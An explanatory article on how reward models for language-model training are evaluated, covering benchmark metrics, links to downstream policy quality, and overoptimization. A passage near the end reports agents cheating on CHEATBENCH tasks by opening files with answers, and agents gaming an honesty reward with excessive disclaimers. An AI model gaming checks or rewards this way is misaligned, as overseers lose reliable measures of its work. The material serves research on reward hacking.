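The Ties domain needs its own metric, because a prompt has several right answers. Suppose two reward models score five answers to "Name a color of the rainbow":

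| Answer | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Pink (wrong) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both reward models score every right answer above every wrong one, so both count as accurate. The second check is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one exceeds the spread among the right answers. For the first model, the gap is 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5 and the spread is 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6, so it passes. For the second model, the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 3.5, so it fails. A policy trained against the second model would gain seven times as much reward from replacing "violet" with "red" as from replacing "pink" with "violet." The Ties score is a weighted combination of the two checks.

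The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as each Focus prompt. If every prompt counted equally, Skywork's score would rise from 84.1 to 88.7. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others, so its averages aren't comparable with the standard ones. Scores can differ even when the test is nominally the same. Huang and colleagues list the same Skywork model at 74.5, almost ten points below the score in Malik and colleagues' own table.

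That 84.1 was the highest score in the ranking Malik and colleagues published at the 2026 ICLR conference. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which tracks published results, lists 86.5 for the Skywork version trained on 40 million pairs. It also lists a high of 92.1 without naming the model, so it is hard to know whether that result used the full test. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* database, which holds results for 188 models, marks RewardBench 2 as not yet saturated.

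### Calibration, ROC curves and rankings of chatbots

Accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 1.5 becomes 15, and the predicted chance of winning rises from 82% to more than 99.9999%. A reward model is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a predicted 82% chance of winning do win 82% of the time. One measure that penalizes overconfidence is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 1 is a win, 0 is a loss, and a lower score is better. If the favored answer wins 82% of the time, accuracy is 82% whether the model predicts 82% or near-certainty, but the Brier score is about 0.15 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

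Another measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the shares of right and wrong answers that score above a threshold, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, even if they respond to different prompts. Suppose a right explanation of opportunity cost scores 2.0 and a wrong one scores 0.5, while a right recipe for lentil soup scores −3.0 and a wrong one scores −4.0. The right answer scores higher in each pair, so accuracy is 100%. But the right recipe scores below the wrong explanation, so only three of the four comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are correct, and the AUC is 0.75.

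The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the offset between prompts undetermined, so this AUC unfairly penalizes the reward model for differences it wasn't trained to get right. Frick and colleagues correct for the offset by rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which would raise the AUC in the example to 1.0. In their results, the ranking of reward models also depends on which model wrote the answers. On answers from Claude 3 Haiku, OffsetBias had an AUC of 0.650 and InternLM2-7B-Reward had 0.569. On answers from Llama 3 8B, OffsetBias had 0.583 and InternLM2 had 0.655. A developer choosing between the two would need to test them on answers from their own policy.

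Reward models can also rank whole chatbots. Frick and colleagues compared each reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots in PPE with human voters' ranking, using Spearman correlation, which is 100% when the two orders are identical. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of all 29 systems, 56.6%, but the fifth-highest correlation, 95.5%. This is possible because each chatbot appears in about 1,600 pairs, so mistakes mostly cancel out if they don't favor any particular chatbot. In policy training, by contrast, the updates depend on the scores of individual answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and Spearman correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

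### The limit set by disagreement

When people disagree, no reward model can match every vote. If 80% of voters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model that favors A will match 80% of their votes, the highest accuracy possible on this pair. Two voters picked at random would agree on it 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Agreement between people therefore sets bounds on the highest possible accuracy, but the two are not the same.

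*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. If people split about 75 to 25 on every pair, they would agree 63% of the time, and the best possible accuracy would be 75%. They would also agree 63% of the time if they were unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the best possible accuracy would then be only 63%. The best possible accuracy on the dataset therefore lies between 63% and 75%. By the same reasoning, it lies between 73% and 84% for InstructGPT's labelers, who agreed about 73% of the time.

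In PPE's 2024 results, the best system, a group of language models judging together, matched 68.6% of human votes, and the best trained reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6%. Wizwand now lists 79.8% for the Skywork model trained on 40 million pairs, so at least some of the shortfall in 2024 must have come from the earlier models and not from disagreement among voters. The newer model predicts these voters better, but the answers it prefers aren't necessarily more accurate or useful, since the voters may reward length and style.

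Wrong labels also make good reward models look more alike. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's labels are wrong at random. A reward model that is right 95% of the time will match 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the labels, and one that is right 85% of the time will match 71%. A real difference of 10 points shrinks to 6, which is hard to detect on a small test.

Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid much of this noise but take more work to build. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the answers and then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four. They discarded the items where the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. They checked every math item by hand, because even strong language models were unreliable at grading them. The safety items are harder to check. Malik and colleagues removed several contested categories, but one remaining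 item treats a refusal as the right response to a request for instructions on building a homemade tattoo gun. A developer with a more permissive policy might reasonably prefer an answer that gives instructions and explains the risk of infection, and would then count a reward model's "mistake" on this item as correct.

### Contamination and tuning to the benchmark

Accuracy on a benchmark is also misleading if the test items leak into the training data, because a reward model can then score well by memorizing labels. The risk is high for benchmarks that take their prompts from public sources, as RewardBench and the correctness part of PPE do. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that anyone can refresh the human part of PPE with new votes from Chatbot Arena. Malik and colleagues chose unpublished prompts for most of RewardBench 2 and checked them for overlap with twenty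 common evaluations. But RewardBench 2 is now public, so models trained after its release may have seen its prompts.

Developers can also inflate a score without any leak. If they try many datasets and settings and keep whichever reward model does best on RewardBench, they will favor choices that happen to suit RewardBench. Several reward models reached about 95% on it, but results in Huang and colleagues' paper show that a higher score there did not always mean a higher score on a new test, RewardBench 2. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 95.0 on the original benchmark and 72.5 on the new one, while a 70-billion-parameter model from Malik and colleagues scored 90.2 and 76.1.

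Malik and colleagues found more general signs of such tuning. Scores on the two benchmarks were more closely correlated for their own reward models, which they hadn't tuned to either benchmark, than for other developers' models. The correlation was 0.97 across 17 of their models, but this figure is somewhat inflated because they deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed labels, and models that fail on every benchmark raise the correlation. Other developers' models also vary more in design, which could weaken the correlation without any tuning.

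### Long answers and research reports

Most of these benchmarks use answers no longer than a few hundred words. Huang and colleagues built Long-form RewardBench from answers of at least 200 tokens, and the chosen answers average about 3,200 tokens. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. Each reasoning item has one chosen answer and one rejected answer, while the other items have one chosen answer and three rejected ones. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model had the best overall score, 74.9%.

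A program checked the reasoning items, but GPT-4o supplied the labels for the other four subsets. It wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat the others. When GPT-4o was tested on those four subsets and picked the best answer directly, it scored between 46% and 60%. Writing out criteria evidently changed its choices a great deal, which makes it less certain that the labels reflect what people would prefer. Reward models may also score higher on this benchmark by favoring longer answers, because the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones in every subset.

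The reasoning items are firmer evidence of a weakness. Most scalar reward models got about 70% of them right (guessing would get 50%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which lets a language model work through a long solution step by step before judging it. In a separate test, they planted one error at different points in answers of different lengths. The error's position affected accuracy for both kinds of model, but the answer's length mattered much more for generative models than for scalar ones.

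Research reports are harder still. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected reports that AI agents had written after searching the web, most of them between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. They grouped reports on the same question into 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. They limited length differences within a group to 10% so that length would not indicate which report was better, and they excluded groups with large gaps in quality. Language models scored the reports against detailed criteria, and evaluators with doctorates or in doctoral programs removed cases where they completely disagreed with the result.

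The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that leads Malik and colleagues' ranking was the best scalar reward model on the pairs, choosing correctly 68.1% of the time. With 160 pairs, the margin of error is about ±7 points, which is too wide to distinguish its accuracy from that of several rivals, but it clearly did far worse than on ordinary chat. The two DPO models scored 44.4% and 40.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

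Language models acting as judges did better. GPT-4.1 chose correctly on 91.9% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average over all the tasks. The comparison may favor Gemini, because a larger model from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied many of the original scores. GPT-4.1's accuracy depended heavily on the format. When it read four reports at once, it found the best one 57.6% of the time and put all four in the right order 33.3% of the time, while guessing would get the order right about 4% of the time. The Skywork model, which scores each report separately, found the best of four 66.7% of the time, almost the same rate as on pairs. The figures for sets of four could easily shift, because there were only 33 sets and a different result on one would change a figure by 3 percentage points.

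## Testing a reward model by the policy it produces

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly as a way to predict how much the model will improve answers. They can measure this directly by using the reward model to train a policy, or to pick the best of N answers, and then judging the resulting answers. The quality of those answers is the reward model's downstream performance. Researchers who measured accuracy and downstream performance for the same reward models have reported correlations between the two from below zero to 0.87. Accuracy usually predicts downstream performance better when the reward model only selects among answers than when it is used to train a policy.

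### Policy regret and the normalized drop ratio

Training against an imperfect reward model costs the policy some ground-truth reward. This loss, compared with training against the ground truth itself, is called policy regret. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for policies that stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. If J(π) is the average ground-truth reward of policy π's answers, then

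regret = [highest J − J(π)] / [highest J − lowest J]

where the highest and lowest values are over all policies within the limit. Regret is 0 for the best of these policies and 1 for the worst. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, because that would require finding the best and worst policies, and it is hard to make a training run end at a chosen KL divergence. Wen and colleagues therefore estimate the loss with the normalized drop ratio:

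NDR = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

Here π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy trained against the reward model, and π* is a policy trained against the ground truth with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy's answers have an average ground-truth reward of 1.0, which rises to 3.0 after training against the ground truth and to 2.5 after training against the reward model. The ratio is then 1.5/2.0 = 0.75, so training against the reward model achieved three quarters of the gain from training against the ground truth. Despite the word "drop," a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 1 means the policy does as well as one trained against the ground truth, 0 means no improvement over the starting policy, and a negative ratio means that training made the answers worse.

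The ratio can exceed 1, because π* is what one training method achieved, not the best possible policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* how a wrong reward can help. In their simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one is worth 0.8, and all the others are worth −1. If the mediocre answer is much more common at the start, training on these true values makes it more common still, and the policy stays stuck on it for a long time. If a faulty reward function gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

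### What a fair test holds fixed

To isolate the effect of the reward model, experimenters have to keep everything else the same, including the starting policy, the prompts, the algorithm and its settings, the amount of training, and the judge of the final answers. Wen and colleagues started every policy from Llama 3 8B Instruct, used identical hyperparameters and set the KL penalty to zero. Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO and fixed the random draw that decided which lower-ranked answer became the rejected one in each pair.

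Which reward model produces the better policy can depend on how long the policies are trained. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models to judge which of two drafts was better. After 460 steps, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge had an Elo rating of 542, and one trained with a fine-tuned judge had a rating of 501. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had peaked at 803 earlier in training, so an experimenter who stopped at that peak would have picked the fine-tuned judge.

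Identical settings can also favor some reward models over others. With the same KL penalty weight β, a reward model with widely spaced scores lets the policy move further from its starting point than one with narrowly spaced scores. Malik and colleagues instead tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint from training. This gives each reward model a better chance of producing a good policy, but it hides any decline after that checkpoint.

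Training runs also vary by chance. Shang and colleagues averaged three runs for each combination of 13 reward models and four policies, for a total of 156 runs in their main comparison. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to score 128,000 answers, trained a policy for each reward model, and then collected votes from people for six days. They limited the experiment to nine reward models because of the expense. If a policy turns out badly, the result alone doesn't show whether the reward model or the optimization was at fault.

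### Reward models that differ only in label noise

Corrupting the training data by controlled amounts produces reward models of varying quality. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference pairs, each with a different share of the labels flipped. The smaller sets of flips were contained in the larger ones, so training sets with 5% and 15% of labels flipped would disagree on 10% of the pairs. Each reward model then served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

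For each combination, accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the proxy ranked in the same order as the ground-truth model, and the normalized drop ratio measured the outcome. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also took the policy produced by the most accurate proxy and averaged the reciprocal of that policy's rank, which is 1 for the best policy and 0.5 for the second best. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so the most accurate reward model often failed to produce the best policy. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different outcomes.

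How well a reward model's accuracy predicted the policy's performance depended on the quality of the answers in each test pair. Accuracy on the policy's own answers did not consistently predict performance better than accuracy on other models' answers. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes more aggressively and pushes the policy toward answers near the top of the scale, where the reward model's ability to distinguish good answers from very good ones matters more.

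The choice of prompts also mattered. For best-of-N, the outcome on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but between 0.24 and 0.34 with accuracy in the other categories. For PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and the mathematics outcome was only 0.15. This may be because PPO updates a single policy on all the prompts together, so training on one kind of prompt affects answers to the others.

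When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the forecast improved slightly, with the correlation rising from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For the same total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two, and when the number of comparisons was fixed, the benefit shrank quickly for best-of-N and was insignificant for PPO. Calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

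These results show how much random label noise hurts. Real reward models also have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers, and flipping labels at random doesn't reproduce them.

### Blind votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues had people judge the policies. They selected nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training set had 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena, and the starting policy generated 16 answers to each. Each reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and a randomly drawn lower-ranked answer became the rejected one. They trained the policies on these pairs with DPO and entered them in Chatbot Arena in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

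The table gives each policy's rating next to its reward model's accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs. The ratings have margins of error of about ±10 points.

| Reward model used for training | Policy's Arena rating | Accuracy on correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
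| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best one raised the rating by only 38 points, so its policy would win about 55% of votes against the starting policy. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model clearly beat the 20-billion-parameter version, although the larger one was more accurate on the correctness pairs. Nemotron, by far the largest of the nine, came last. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), however, reports that a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained better policies than a 7-billion-parameter one, partly because policies trained with the smaller model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers.

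Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, while agreement with people's overall ranking of chatbots barely predicted them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 chatbots in PPE nearly as voters did but got many individual pairs wrong, and training with it did not improve the policy. This supports the advice to choose a reward model for training by its accuracy on individual pairs.

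A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the resulting policy's performance better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues split the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and rescaled the scores to make the categories comparable. When they summarized each reward model by a score near the bottom of its range, the correlation rose to 0.80. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

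RewardBench scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with the ratings. All nine reward models had high scores, and small differences within such a narrow range may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than quality. The result therefore doesn't show that reward models with higher RewardBench scores are generally worse.

The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared many combinations of metrics and categories, and the highest of many correlations tends to be too high. The metric is also closely similar to the outcome, since both come from Chatbot Arena votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' ratings for style, the correlations with human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with correctness metrics didn't change.

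### A strong forecast for best-of-N and a plateau for PPO

Malik and colleagues started with best-of-N sampling, which requires no training, so they could test far more reward models. The supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models was then judged by the test score of the answers it rated highest, one per prompt. They chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones gave so many right answers that the choice among them mattered less.

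A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated with its average on the seven tests at 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain. The mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and coding tests well, while Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

They then used 17 of their own reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO, using prompts from the Tulu data, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table groups the runs by how the reward model was made, and each cell gives the lowest and highest score in the group. "Usual data" means the Tulu pairs, alone or combined with the Skywork pairs.

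| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, usual data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first group, reward models whose benchmark scores differed by 19 points produced almost equally good policies. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, the second-lowest score in the group. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, the worst of which reduced the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher benchmark score no longer predicted a better policy.

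The plateau was also close to the score from DPO, which needs no separate reward model. A version of Tulu 3 8B trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, which is 0.4 points below the best of the 17 PPO runs.

### Reward models from another lineage

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO training with them barely improved the policy. In one comparison, Malik and colleagues changed only the starting model and trained each reward model on the Tulu data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The two reward models built on Tulu scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2 and produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 on the benchmark, but its policy scored only 56.4.

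Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and use the same tokenizer, but they differ in their later training. The gap persisted when Malik and colleagues lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, so it isn't just a result of one poorly chosen penalty. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, all of which gave the Llama-based reward models high scores.

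Reward models also produced worse policies when their training prompts were unlike the prompts used in PPO. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork data had this mismatch, and their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine in the first group.

Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should follow the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the finished model. This advice is sensible for PPO, but their experiments don't explain why lineage matters, and the effect may not extend to other methods. In the PPE experiment, which used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Skywork's reward model from the Llama 3.1 family gave no improvement, while InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter model, from a different family, raised the policy's rating by 26 points. DPO may be less sensitive to lineage because the reward model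 only ranks a fixed set of answers and doesn't score what the policy writes later.

### When the choice of statistic decides the verdict

A benchmark's apparent success can also depend on how its creators measure the correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular user. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters found both factual, relevant and helpful, although the answers that avoided the criteria scored somewhat lower.

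Ma and colleagues checked the benchmark against downstream performance by using six reward models with a small policy, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged the answers against each user's criteria. The table averages the results over three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
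| Skywork V2 Llama 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

Ma and colleagues emphasize normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engines that gives most weight to the top of a ranking. NDCG was 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO, where 1 is a perfect match. The Spearman correlations for the same rankings were only 0.26 and 0.37.

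The two statistics disagree because most of the NDCG score comes from the benchmark putting InternLM2 7B, the reward model that produced the best policy, first. This version of the formula gives the six reward models 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1 points, from best policy to worst, and discounts those points more the lower the benchmark ranks the model. Any ranking of six that puts the right model first therefore gets at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order, in which case the Spearman correlation would be −0.14. NDCG suits a developer who only wants to find the best reward model, but a score of 0.93 here is weak evidence that the rest of the ranking is right.

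The rest of the ranking was poor. InternLM2 1.8B came last in accuracy, not far above guessing, yet it produced the second-best results with both methods. InternLM2 7B beat the 20B version, as it had in the PPE experiment. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs in every subject area. That makes the accuracies precise, but a correlation across six models is still very uncertain, and even a Spearman correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

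Some of the PPO results may reflect unstable training. The policy trained with InternLM2 20B scored 0.21 on lifestyle questions but less than 0.01 on both arts and society, where the untrained policy scored 0.12 and 0.14. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may have contributed to the instability. The benchmark still correlated more strongly with outcomes than the two older personalized benchmarks they tested, whose Spearman correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

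### Why the correlations differ

The algorithm is part of the explanation. Best-of-N sampling is nearly the same task as a benchmark with four answers per question, while PPO moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the benchmark. Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. Ma and colleagues found the reverse, but they tested only six reward models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The DPO training in PPE falls between best-of-N and PPO, because it changes the policy's weights but uses only answers from the starting policy.

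The correlation also depends on how widely the reward models vary in quality, because ranking several good ones by the policies they train is much harder than telling a terrible one from a good one. In Malik and colleagues' published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO outcome is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but falls to 0.21 without the worst one. For best-of-16, the correlation across the remaining 16 models is still 0.87, so the narrower range alone doesn't explain the weak correlation for PPO.

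What counts as a good outcome depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues built their simulated judge from the same starting model and data as the reward models under test, so the two had much in common. Human votes and mathematics tests can also favor different answers. Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate of two kinds of judge produced the worse policy in seven of eight comparisons. However, their ground truth was itself a language model, and a limited follow-up using a different language model as ground truth was inconclusive.

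Shang and colleagues ran the broadest test so far with policy-gradient training. They used RLOO to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 13 reward models that had a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in ground-truth reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The results were similar with a different ground-truth model, different prompts, or a GPT model as the judge. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 for reward models that write out their judgments.

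These figures are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, although both experiments used a simulated judge and a policy-gradient method. A likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in label noise, while reward models with different origins also differ in other ways that affect training, such as the spread of their scores.

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy also counts harmless mistakes. In policy-gradient training, an answer generally becomes more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt average 1.0, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.2 and a worse one 0.5. The order is wrong, but training is unlikely to make the worse answer more common because it still scores below average. If it scored 1.5, training would make it more common.

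Their harm-aware accuracy therefore ignores a ranking mistake when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Computing it requires sampling answers from the policy, and the same reward model can get a different result for each policy. To compare it with ordinary accuracy, they measured how much of the possible gain in ground-truth reward a developer would lose by training with the reward model each metric ranked first instead of the best one. If the best reward model would raise ground-truth reward by 0.20 and the top-ranked one by 0.15, the loss is 25%. Harm-aware accuracy typically led to smaller losses and correlated more strongly with the outcome than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

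## Overoptimization: when the score rises and quality falls

Training against a reward model can lead to overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores for the answers keep rising while their ground-truth reward stalls or falls.

A reward model's accuracy is measured on pairs collected in advance, but an optimizer searches for high scores, so it finds overrated answers much more often than a random test would. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. The fault would barely affect its accuracy on random answers, but best-of-1,000 sampling would draw at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time, and would return it if no other answer scored higher.

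Overoptimization also differs from an agent getting around a fixed check. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks with an opportunity to cheat, such as working out where a photograph was taken when a nearby file contained the coordinates. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The agents cheated by taking deliberate steps, such as opening the file. In overoptimization, the policy only has to write answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. The distinction can be unclear, though. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic rolled back after agents learned, among other things, to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

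### Selecting for noise

In the simplest case, an answer's score r is its true quality q plus noise z, where q and z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. An answer can then score highly because q is high or because z is high, so selecting for a high score selects for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, one of several forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

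For normal variables, the expected value of q at a given r lies on a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of q and r divided by the variance of r. The noise is independent of q, so the covariance is just Var(q), and the variance of r is Var(q) + Var(z). Therefore

expected q at score r = r · Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(z)]

The fraction on the right is also ρ², the square of the correlation between score and quality, so the expected gain in quality is ρ² times the gain in score. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, ρ² is 0.5. The best of 16 answers will score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 above average.

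The same correlation determines accuracy. For two random answers to a prompt, the difference in score and the difference in quality also have correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which for normal variables happens with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

When ρ² = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/4 and accuracy is 75%, so with a reward model that is 75% accurate, the actual gain is about half the gain in its scores.

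| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of the score gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

Accuracy here is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the truly better answer in a random pair of the policy's own answers, so benchmark scores can't be compared with the accuracies in this table.

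In this model, more optimization never makes the answers worse, because some part of the gain in score, however small, is always real. Quality can fall only if the error is something other than independent normal noise. In the simulations by Wen and colleagues, ground-truth reward hardly fell for some pairs of proxy and ground truth but fell clearly for others with similar accuracy.

One possible cause is heavy-tailed noise in the reward model's scores, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score then almost always comes from the noise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the noise is independent of quality and has much heavier tails, then as the score cutoff rises, the average quality of the answers above it returns to the average before selection. Quality falls below that level only if the errors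 are worse on particular kinds of answers, especially ones unlike the training data.

### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues measured the decline in quality in a simulation, because human labels would have cost too much. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling and PPO.

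They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so best-of-16 has a KL divergence of about 1.8 and a d of about 1.35. If R is the gain in ground-truth reward, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first and b sets how fast the harm builds up. With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, where the gain is 1.25. The gain would fall to zero at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines more gradually because log d grows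 slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models were more resistant to overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fit reward models of every size, while *b* fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

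In a comparison of only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started at a higher quality and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and ground-truth reward was also nearly the same for both policies.

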